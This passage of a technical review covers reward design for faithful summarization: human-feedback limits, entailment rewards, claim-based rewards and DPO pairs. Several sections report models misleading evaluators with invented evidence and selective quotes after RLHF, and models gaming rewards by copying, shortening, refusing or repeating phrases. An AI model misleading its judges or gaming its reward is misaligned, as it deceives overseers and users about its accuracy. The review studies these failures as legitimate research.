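| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Participants marked fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the authors marked more. Participants marked inconsistency more than half as often as the authors did in cautious text, but about one-seventh as often in assertive text.

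The researchers' own rates are rough. They labeled about 60 outputs for each instruction, so their three rates for inconsistency correspond to about 7, 9 and 11 outputs, and the rise could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Several participants marked each output and the researchers took the most common answer, so an error that only one participant noticed usually didn't count. That would lower the participants' rates, but it applied to every tone, so it doesn't explain why participants marked fewer errors in assertive text.

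A bigger problem here is that only one of the three tasks was summarization, and the results combine all three. Participants who doubt a "how to" answer have to do research because it comes with no source, while those who doubt a summary can check the article on the same screen. Confident wording may therefore be less effective at hiding errors in summaries.

Outputs that sounded more assertive also received higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because good answers may sound more assertive. Refusals may also account for some of the correlation, since they are neither assertive nor useful, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

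"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" presents evidence, which it calls preliminary, that preference training makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size, data and starting point, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere. Llama 2's responses were not always assertive. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it warned that this might be illegal and advised against trying, while Command gave a recipe.

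### Missing an error or preferring it

Preference training can favor accuracy even when many labelers miss errors. Suppose two summaries are equally good except that one contains an invented date. If 30% of labelers check the date and reject that summary, and the rest choose at random, labelers prefer the accurate summary 65% of the time (the 30% who check, plus half of the other 70%). The reward model learns to score the accurate summary higher, and training the summarizer on that reward then favors accuracy.

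The accurate summary can lose if the labelers who don't check prefer the inaccurate one, perhaps because the date makes it seem more informative. If 30% of labelers check and the rest choose the inaccurate summary 80% of the time, the accurate summary wins only 44% of the time. If a share *c* of labelers check and always reject the error, the inaccurate summary wins when the others choose it more than 1 / (2(1 − *c*)) of the time, which is 71% when 30% check. Once half of the labelers check, the inaccurate summary can't win a majority.

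So the argument holds only if unsupported claims are attractive as well as hard to notice. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that confident wording could make them both. Extra coverage can also be attractive, as in the wedding-dress comparison. The quality of labelers matters so much because raising the share who check from 10% to 30% raises the threshold from 56% to 71%.

### What trained labelers add

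Developers can hire better labelers than people recruited online and paid by the pair. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI gave new labelers paid training. On some of the training pairs, they learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The company kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. Afterward, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare labelers. They also held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the weakest labelers.

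Labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. On the same set of pairs, the rates were 77% and 73%, a difference within the margin of error. This was a large improvement on the 2019 project, whose labelers often chose differently from the researchers.

The labelers' 77% agreement with researchers counters the complaint that labelers are careless compared with the people who designed the task. But it doesn't show that labelers catch unsupported claims, because researchers working through many pairs could miss the same ones. The figure also comes from comparisons of fairly weak summaries, written by OpenAI's smaller supervised model. Across all the training comparisons, the researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them about 73% of the time.

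When researchers discussed their comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from points that one person had overlooked or weighed differently, although people can also talk each other into agreeing. Discussing 65,000 comparisons would be very expensive, but a developer could discuss a small sample and use the results to check the ordinary labels.

OpenAI had labelers interpret each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguity. The same practice could expose misleading claims. For the story about the toddler on the plane, a labeler might have written that an inquiry had cleared the airline, then discovered that the article only reported the airline's own defense. The method seems less useful for catching a small invention such as a wrong age, because the labeler would understand it and might never think to check it.

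### What labeler agreement does to a reward model

If labelers often overlook errors, it might help to train the reward model only on pairs where they agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They took pairs that more than one person had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread of agreement, and one chosen at random.

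They trained a reward model on each set and compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings rank the summaries in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row gives ROUGE-1 for comparison.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency (faithfulness) | Fluency | Relevance (coverage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
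| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The reward model trained on a balanced spread was the best at predicting people's choices on new pairs and the best guide to coherence and relevance. But it was a worse guide to faithfulness than ROUGE-1, which doesn't use the source. Evidently, a reward model can become good at predicting preferences without becoming good at recognizing faithful summaries. This is the best support here for the third step of the argument.

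The high-agreement set's advantage may depend partly on which pairs happened to be in it, so it does not establish that developers who want faithful summaries should train on unanimous pairs. Gooding and Mansoor say that the random set had much the same mix of agreement as the balanced one, yet its correlation with faithfulness was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the balanced set. Unanimous pairs might still contain more blatant errors for the reward model to learn from, since such errors would lead everyone to the same choice.

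Unanimous choices aren't always based on accuracy. In one pair, all 22 labelers rejected a summary about dating a married man that included the confusing sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me." In another pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, the labelers split 11 to 11 between two reasonable summaries.

The result for the lowest-agreement pairs is clearer, since the reward model trained on them did worst on every quality. This only partly fits OpenAI's experience, because leaving out low-confidence labels hadn't improved its reward model. Low-agreement pairs may be useful in a mixture but poor on their own. Gooding and Mansoor also trained a small summarizer against each reward model, and the balanced spread gave the best results. However, they measured these results only with ROUGE, which doesn't measure whether summaries are faithful.

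### Optimizing too hard

In OpenAI's experiment with weaker KL penalties, labelers' approval at first rose with the reward model's scores, but fell as training pushed the scores higher.

The most heavily trained summarizer is known mainly for its rudeness and odd spelling, but it also seems to have had a problem with accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes eight of its summaries, and six of them mention an attempt at compromise, even though the posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge, a roommate's rent, strangers who ask about old scars, and a year of unemployment. None of the eight reference summaries mentions a compromise. One or two of the posters may have tried one, but it is much more likely that the summarizer had learned a phrase that scored highly and used it whether or not it was true. Each of its eight summaries also ends with some kind of plea,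 such as "pls halp", which may be an extreme version of the reward models' tendency to favor requests for advice.

This kind of over-optimization also happens with ROUGE, which is not learned from human preferences. When the researchers generated many summaries and picked the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than it did with their reward models.

The experiment shows that optimization can magnify a reward model's mistakes, but not that it can magnify labelers' mistakes, because labelers could see that these summaries were bad. A developer can catch the reward model's mistakes by having people check the output again, and can limit them with a stronger KL penalty, as OpenAI did for its final models. If labelers missed the same errors as the reward model, their approval would keep rising while accuracy stayed the same, and having them check again wouldn't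 help.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this pattern in programming and in answering questions about long passages, not in summarization. For the question-answering task, the researchers used a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to judge which answer was correct.

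They tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in how often people approved the answer | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
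| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. In programming, they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and most of them got worse at judging its answers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it gave more of them, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

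The time limit is the strongest reason for caution. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could only search for relevant parts. With enough time, people might have caught many more of the errors. But the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and training against that model still produced more convincing wrong answers.

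Some of what the model learned would also matter for summaries. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterward, they were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. The model also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even someone who looked them up. A summary that quotes selectively would be just as hard to detect.

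But a summarizer usually doesn't have to argue for an answer. The model in this experiment had to choose one of two answers, and if it chose the wrong one, it could win approval only with a misleading argument. A summarizer can nearly always write something true instead, so the pressure to mislead is probably weaker. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other tasks because human judges have the same weaknesses there. That is plausible, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for summaries, and for models newer than Llama 2.

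### Help with finding flaws

If people miss errors because checking is hard, one solution is to make checking easier. In the OpenAI experiment with planted flaws, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The researchers showed some labelers up to eight critiques of each summary, most promising first, and the labelers could use, edit or ignore them.

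With this help, labelers found about 50% more faults and weren't noticeably slower. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. On summaries the model had written itself, labelers found a fault in 78% with help and 54% without. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether labelers were accepting whatever complaints the model suggested by having the people who wrote the misleading summaries judge whether each listed fault was real. These writers accepted 71% of the faults that assisted labelers listed and 73% of those that unassisted labelers listed, so the help led labelers to find more real faults without making their lists much less reliable.

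Critiques helped labelers most in finding faults of coverage. They helped least with faults of accuracy, which people are most likely to miss, and the increase in the number found was modest. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model's yes-or-no judgments of whether a summary was flawed suggested that its critiques may also have left out some faults it could detect.

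The experiment also did not include preference training. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help labelers compare answers, but found that harder to study and switched to listing faults. A labeler who knows that both summaries have errors still has to decide which is worse, and may still choose the fuller one.

Better models make the labelers' job harder. Labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models in the study, and in over 30% of those from the strongest. This is partly because the stronger models made fewer mistakes, but even when labelers had found a fault in a summary, models had more trouble writing a useful critique of the summary if a stronger model had written it. The stronger models also wrote better critiques, and in this study critiques improved faster than summaries became harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues don't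 assume this will last, and note that reinforcement learning on both tasks could change it.

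## Rewarding summaries that follow from the source

If labelers overlook unsupported claims, a developer can use a program to find them. In 2023, Roit and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning and KL penalty of OpenAI's method but replaced the reward model with an entailment classifier, so the reward depends on whether a summary follows from its source rather than on which summary people would choose. The method needed no new human judgments of summaries because the classifier was trained on general examples of entailment.

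### The reward

Training starts from a summarizer that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reward for a summary *y* is

*R*(*y*) = (1 − α) log *P*(*y*) − α log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

Here *P*(*y*) is the classifier's probability that the source entails the summary *y*. As before, *p*(*y*) and *p*₀(*y*) are the summary's probabilities under the current and starting models. The weight α balances faithfulness, as measured by the classifier, against staying close to the starting model. Staying close matters because the classifier doesn't measure relevance or readability, and the starting model has already learned to write relevant, readable summaries.

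Dividing the formula by 1 − α puts it in the same form as OpenAI's reward, with log *P*(*y*) as the score and β = α / (1 − α). The ideal summarizer therefore multiplies each summary's starting probability by *P*(*y*) raised to the power (1 − α) / α, which is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.2. If two summaries start out equally likely and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, the ideal summarizer produces the first about 323 times as often as the second when α is 0.1, and about 13 times as often when α is 0.2.

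The score also can't exceed zero, because it is the logarithm of a probability, whereas a learned preference score has no such limit. Once the classifier is nearly certain, raising its probability further adds little reward. Between summaries with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the ideal odds at α = 0.1 are only 1.4 to 1.

### Results on news articles

Roit and colleagues tested the method mainly on XSum, whose one-sentence reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. Three people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles, answering yes or no to whether each summary was fully supported by the article, whether it captured the main idea, and whether it was concise. The table shows their "yes" answers for the 11-billion-parameter models and the classifier's pass rate on the full test set.

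| Training | Passes the classifier | Fully supported | Main idea | Concise | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, without the references that failed the classifier | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty (α = 0.1) | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

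With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that raters found fully supported rose by 29 points, more than doubling. The paper gives a margin of error of under six points for these ratings, but it was calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. Counting each summary once would widen the margin to about ten points, which is still far too small to explain the rise.

The second row shows the results of a simpler use of the same classifier, removing about 40% of the training examples. This barely changed the human ratings. Reinforcement learning probably helped more because it corrected the model's own errors. Raters also accepted the summaries it produced far more often than XSum's references, which the model had originally learned to imitate.

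The two entailment-trained models differed in sampling temperature as well as α, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. When the researchers varied the two settings separately, a weaker penalty raised the pass rate and made summaries shorter.

Raters found nearly all the summaries comprehensible both before training (99.0%) and after it (98.7%), as one would expect of single sentences.

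### Why raters were stricter than the classifier

The classifier passed 94.7% of the best model's summaries, while raters accepted 56.6%. Part of the gap arises because raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article. The classifier gave each summary a single probability and passed it if that probability was above 0.5, so a small doubt about one name wouldn't make the summary fail.

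The classifier also missed small additions, such as the Irish ambassador's title, so training against it can't remove errors of this kind. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier's background knowledge sometimes overrode the article's text.

The gap between the classifier and the raters was about as wide before training (37 points) as after it (38), which suggests that the summarizer had not learned to fool the classifier. If raters would have rejected everything the classifier rejected, they turned down about 57% of the supervised summaries that passed and about 40% of the entailment-trained ones. On that rough estimate, a summary that passed was more likely to satisfy raters after training than before, whereas fooling the classifier would have made it less likely. But the classifier is still a poor guarantee of faithfulness if raters reject 40% of the summaries it approves.

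### Comparison with human feedback

Roit and colleagues also trained on OpenAI's collection of Reddit posts and compared their models' summaries with those OpenAI had released from its human-feedback model. As a second check, they used Q², which generates questions about a summary's claims and compares the answers with those found in the source. They also tested the same models, trained only on Reddit posts, on CNN/DailyMail news articles.

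| Summarizer | Reddit: passes the classifier | Reddit: Q² score | Reddit: length in tokens | News: passes the classifier | News: Q² score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 | 92.5% | 69.5 |
| OpenAI's human-feedback model | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 | 91.5% | 70.4 |
| Entailment-trained | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 | 95.0% | 71.1 |

The first two rows don't show that human feedback left accuracy unchanged, because the supervised model in the table is Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, not the model that OpenAI started from. Measuring the effect of human feedback requires scoring OpenAI's own summaries from before and after the training. OpenAI's labelers did this, and they gave the feedback-trained models higher accuracy scores.

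The human-feedback summaries were also about a third longer, so they had more room for unsupported claims. If every token carries the same small risk of such a claim, 37-token summaries would pass about 92% of the time at the supervised model's rate. The human-feedback summaries passed 94.6% of the time. The assumption is crude, but it suggests that human feedback had a modest advantage despite the apparent tie.

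The entailment-trained model came first, but it had been trained against the classifier that scored it, so Q² is the fairer test. The model also scores highest on Q² on both collections. On XSum, the same training raised the Q² score from 41.1 to 54.8, so the gains there don't depend on the peculiarities of one classifier. The lead on news is small, though, and the two measures give different results for whether human feedback or plain supervision came second.

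Nobody rated the Reddit summaries by hand for this comparison. On XSum, the classifier passed more than twice as many supervised summaries as raters accepted, so a 94% pass rate may hide errors that one model makes more often than another.

### How the summaries changed

To see how training changed the summaries, Roit and colleagues compared the stronger-penalty model's summaries of 200 articles at successive stages. They picked 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed from one stage to the next, usually from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail such as a time, place or reason in 27 cases, replaced a detail with something vaguer in 13, changed the main claim in 16, and swapped one participant or detail for another in 8. Some cases involved more than one change.

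One summary first said that two astronauts had landed in Florida after a year on the International Space Station, and a later version said that they had "returned to Earth". The astronauts who returned from a year-long stay in March 2016 landed in Kazakhstan, so if the article was about them, the vaguer version fixed an error. Naming the right country would have been even better, but riskier.

Another summary said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version omitted the suspected crime and gave the boy's age as four, which the classifier accepted. At least one of the two ages must be wrong.

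Leaving out a detail improves a summary when the source didn't support the detail or the reader didn't need it. If the article did mention manslaughter, leaving it out is a loss, because readers would want to know why the police made arrests. The entailment reward doesn't distinguish between these cases. It increases when a summary drops any detail that the classifier scores as poorly supported, however important, and includes no bonus for keeping one it scores as well supported.

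XSum is a favorable test for rewarding summaries that follow from the source, because many of the details that the reward removed were unsupported. On a dataset with faithful references, more of the details it removed would be worth keeping.

The human ratings only partly show whether the shorter summaries were better. Raters counted a summary as concise if it had no details beyond the key information, so shortening would naturally raise that score. Raters weren't asked whether anything important was missing. The rise in summaries that captured the main idea, from 61.6% to 78.0%, is better evidence that the summaries weren't just shorter. But under the rating guidelines, a summary could miss the main idea by getting key details wrong, so fixing those errors may explain some of the rise.

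The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, satisfied the classifier by shortening its summaries to half the length of the references, while the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can better satisfy both parts of the reward. The penalty also works better when it compares the summarizer with a strong starting model, because a strong model gives uninformative summaries a low probability. For their main results with the small model, they used a low sampling temperature because its training was unstable.

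Any reward that judges a summary as a whole encourages the model to drop claims, because a summary with fewer claims is more likely to be free of errors. The model can therefore raise its reward without making the remaining claims more reliable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a stricter reward for general answers, which is 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the KL penalty to preserve the correct answers that the model already gives.

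### Paying for what a summary includes

More recent work adds a reward for coverage. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. During training, it also listed the claims in each note and checked each set of claims against the other text. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains.

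The reward was proportional to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. A note that made one of 20 possible correct claims and no others would have perfect precision but a recall of 5%, so its F1 would be under 10%. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same source and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

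Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2% on conversations held back from training. On a second collection, precision rose by about two points and recall by more than four. Because both sets of scores come from the same GPT-4o checks that supplied the reward, Jhaveri and colleagues also used GPT-5 to evaluate the notes. GPT-5 found fewer omissions and hallucinations after training and more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. Its preferences on factuality were almost even, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage there too.

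F1 can also reward adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. In the simplest case, where every correct claim matches one on the list, adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever the claim's chance of being correct exceeds half the current F1. At the trained model's F1 of 0.78, that threshold is about 39%. Precision rose anyway in this experiment, but a hospital might prefer a reward that penalizes an invented dose more than a missing one. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which trains models to write clinical notes in Thai, adopts the two measures as separate rewards and adds three others, including one for clinical significance.

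Rewarding coverage can make summaries too long. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer to compress the history that an AI agent needs to remember. Its reward depends on how well hidden parts of that history can be reconstructed, and a language model judges the precision and recall of each reconstruction. A summary that preserved nearly everything would score best, so the paper subtracts a penalty for length.

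Rewarding a summary for usefulness can encourage hallucination. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained models to keep a running summary of material such as a scientific paper, so that another model could later use the summary to answer questions. Their main reward measures how much more probable the summary makes the correct answers. They argue that a model could earn this reward by inventing plausible findings that fit those answers but have no support in what it read. They therefore added a second reward for how much the summary reveals about the text it was updated from, so that text unconnected to the source receives less reward.

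Rewarding usefulness can also distort what a summary emphasizes. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded summaries of information about a user from several sources based on how well they helped predict labels such as the user's next action. When the reward was the probability of the correct label, the summaries focused on the user's activities and took little from the other sources. Those activities made predictions more confident, while subtler information barely affected the reward.

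### Copying, padding and refusing

OpenAI's 2019 model learned to copy because labelers rewarded copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards from an automatic checker can also lead models to copy. Its models answered questions from supplied passages, a task close to summarization, and the reward was the share of sentences that the checker marked as supported.

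A model can earn a higher reward by copying more from the source, without getting any better at writing supported sentences of its own. In a collection of answers labeled by people, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the model wrote itself. At those rates, the average reward would be 87.8% for an answer with no copying, about 93% for one that was half copied, and 98.1% for one that was fully copied.

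The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on one set of questions. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
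| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Faithfulness reward and KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Faithfulness reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the faithfulness reward alone, the model nearly stopped writing, and the share of expected answers it included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Adding a penalty blocked one way of raising the reward but left others open. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more questions and wrote shorter, emptier answers. A direct penalty for copying made it decline most questions.

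Roit and colleagues saw little copying on XSum, where the average length of copied passages rose only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.98 on their measure. Their model started from a summarizer that mostly paraphrased, and a one-sentence summary of a whole article is hard to assemble from copied passages. Longer summaries would give a model more opportunity to copy, so the results of Pham and colleagues may be a better guide to those.

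Their remedy gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it itself and the passages support it but the question alone doesn't. It also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. Ordinary GRPO rewards every sentence according to the score of the whole answer, so it reinforces an empty sentence if the rest of the answer scores well.

Across four models and five sets of questions, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators checked one model's answers and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. In blind comparisons of 75 pairs of answers, annotators preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest.

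The method doesn't reward models for declining to answer, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain an answer. A summarizer with the same problem would write a confident summary of a mostly illegible document. The copying test also looks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as original, though the trained models usually wrote fewer close paraphrases than before.

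True and original sentences can still be irrelevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of factual claims in its long answers. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in precision.

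These tricks don't show up in the reward, so somebody has to read the output. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries to check whether their model had learned to repeat topic words to raise its reward. They found no such pattern and think a length penalty may have helped prevent it.

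## Preference pairs chosen by automatic checkers

A checker's verdicts can also be used to build preference pairs. The checker picks the better of two summaries before training, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs. Because the model's new summaries aren't scored during training, it can't learn tricks that raise a score. But DPO makes the model more likely to reproduce whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries from the others, which may not be accuracy.

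### Making pairs without labelers

The most direct method is to collect several summaries of one source and have a checker rank them. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* with 13 summarizers, from older systems such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo. The errors in such pairs are ones that models actually made, but the two summaries usually differ in many other ways too, especially when different models wrote them.

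A developer can instead take a good summary and insert errors, such as a swapped name or date, which leaves little doubt about which version is worse. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, object that inserted errors often don't resemble the ones models make, and that the mix of real errors varies between kinds of text. A model trained on swapped dates may learn little about avoiding other errors, such as merging two people's stories.

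Preference pairs can also be made by having a model revise a flawed summary and marking the revision as better. The errors are then the model's own, and the two versions can stay close in wording. But the revision is only better if the checker found the errors and the model fixed them without making new ones. The feedback to the reviser can cover more than accuracy. *ReFeed* (2025) gives the reviser a verdict on each sentence's faithfulness, and uses a list of the source's key facts to judge what is missing or superfluous.

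### From a source to a training signal

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, made preference pairs by revising summaries. This invented example borrows two errors from their guidelines for spotting hallucinations. Suppose a hospital's notes record that doctors raised a patient's pacemaker rate to 40 and prescribed blood thinners.

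1. The model writes, "We increased your pacemaker rate to 50 and placed you on antibiotics."
2. A detector compares this with the notes and marks "50" and "antibiotics".
3. The model receives the notes and the marked draft, and writes, "We increased your pacemaker rate to 40 and placed you on blood thinners."
4. The revision becomes the preferred summary in the pair, and the draft becomes the rejected one.
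5. DPO raises the probability of the revision relative to the draft.

A summary's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the source and the words before it. The two versions are identical up to "rate to", so those words cancel out, and nearly all of the training signal falls on the number and the drug. Suppose training raises the probability of "40" from 0.2 to 0.4 and of "blood thinners" from 0.1 to 0.3, and lowers the probability of "50" from 0.3 to 0.1 and of "antibiotics" from 0.4 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the revision becomes six times as probable and the draft one-sixth as probable. At β = 0.1, this lowers the DPO loss for the pair from 0.69 to 0.53.

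Training on one pair can't teach a model to check its source, since the model might only learn that pacemaker rates tend to be 40. Over thousands of pairs with different facts, agreement with the source should become the one thing the preferred summaries have in common.

Preference pairs can teach a model to compare its summary with the notes only if the preferred summaries don't have something simpler in common. Suppose the reviser had written, "We adjusted your pacemaker." This is faithful, but also shorter and vaguer than the original. If most revisions look like this, the model can lower its loss by writing less, without comparing anything to the notes. If the reviser tends to add missing facts, the model may learn to write more. If a more polished writer produced the preferred summaries, the model may learn to write with more polish.

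In one set of preference pairs built by Song and colleagues, a model could get most pairs right by recognizing which kind of system had written each summary. Llama 3 70B scored each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the researchers built the pairs from the average scores. Large language models wrote almost 95% of the preferred summaries, while older systems wrote 81% of the rejected ones. When Llama 3 70B checked individual sentences and key facts instead, the older systems accounted for 19% of the preferred summaries and 31% of the rejected ones, so recognizing the kind of system was much less useful.

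### Revised clinical summaries

Seethakantha and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B turn the notes on a hospital stay into a summary for the patient. The notes came from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of hospital records with identifying details removed. A detector marked likely errors in the first draft, and Llama revised it. This repeated until the detector marked no more errors or the process reached a set limit.

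They tried two detectors. MedCAT links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies, which exposes terms that appear in only one of them. The other, which they call MedAlign, was a language model instructed to find errors. The preference-trained model they report was trained on MedCAT's pairs.

Clinicians then judged the summaries without knowing which system had written them. For the error counts, two clinicians marked each summary independently and the team resolved their disagreements. Two clinicians also rated quality from 1 to 5:

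| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinations | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 29 | 3.23 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 4.13 | 4.55 | 4.58 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 22 | 3.95 | 4.48 | 4.53 |
| Preference training on revisions | 15 | 3.90 | 4.28 | 4.05 |

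Preference training cut hallucinations by 48%, from 29 to 15, and the trained model needs no detector or revision when it writes a summary. The trained model also made fewer errors than revision with the same detector, which left 25, even though it had learned from revisions of that kind. DPO can exaggerate the difference between the two sides of a pair, which could explain this result, but with counts this small it could also be luck.

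The error counts probably come from only about 20 summaries per system, because every average rating fits a multiple of 0.025, which is what two clinicians scoring 20 summaries would produce. If the 44 errors before and after training were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Errors cluster within summaries, so the evidence is weaker than that. The paper also labels the preference-trained result as the best of its variants, and picking the best result tends to make a method look better than it is.

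The doubling of errors after supervised fine-tuning is much less likely to be due to chance. The cause is probably the same one that affected XSum, since clinicians who write discharge instructions can use information that isn't in this dataset's notes.

Preference training reduced unsupported additions, such as a condition or procedure that the notes don't mention, from 21 to 7, but contradictions of the notes stayed at 8. Revision with MedCAT left only one contradiction, so the pairs probably contained corrected contradictions, but the model didn't learn to avoid them. Leaving out doubtful details may be easier to learn than copying details correctly, such as a pacemaker rate.

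Relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to say less. The detector probably didn't cause this rise, since revision without a detector raised relevance even more but did not reduce hallucinations. The revision instructions also required adding important facts that the draft lacked and keeping a professional tone, so the preferred summaries differed from the drafts in coverage and style as well as accuracy. These extra differences seem to have helped. Coherence also improved, from 3.83 to 4.28, but revision without a detector achieved 4.25, so this too is weak evidence that removing hallucinations makes a summary easier to follow.

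Hallucinations fell by half in one smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B (from 26 to 13), but only slightly in another, Gemma 3 4B (from 15 to 13). Only one clinician counted these errors. Language models rated the quality of the summaries, and the ratings hardly changed.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, inserted errors into reference summaries of news articles. A program found names, dates and similar items in the reference, and Llama 3.1 8B replaced them with close but false values. In a second prompt, the researchers asked the model to paraphrase at least one sentence and invited it to add detail. The unaltered reference was the preferred summary.

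The researchers warn that a model may learn the style of the preferred summaries rather than their faithfulness if the inserted errors change too much. Their test of this used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4o estimated the share of statements that the source supported:

| Errors in the rejected summary | Supported statements |
| --- | --- |
| No preference pairs | 73% |
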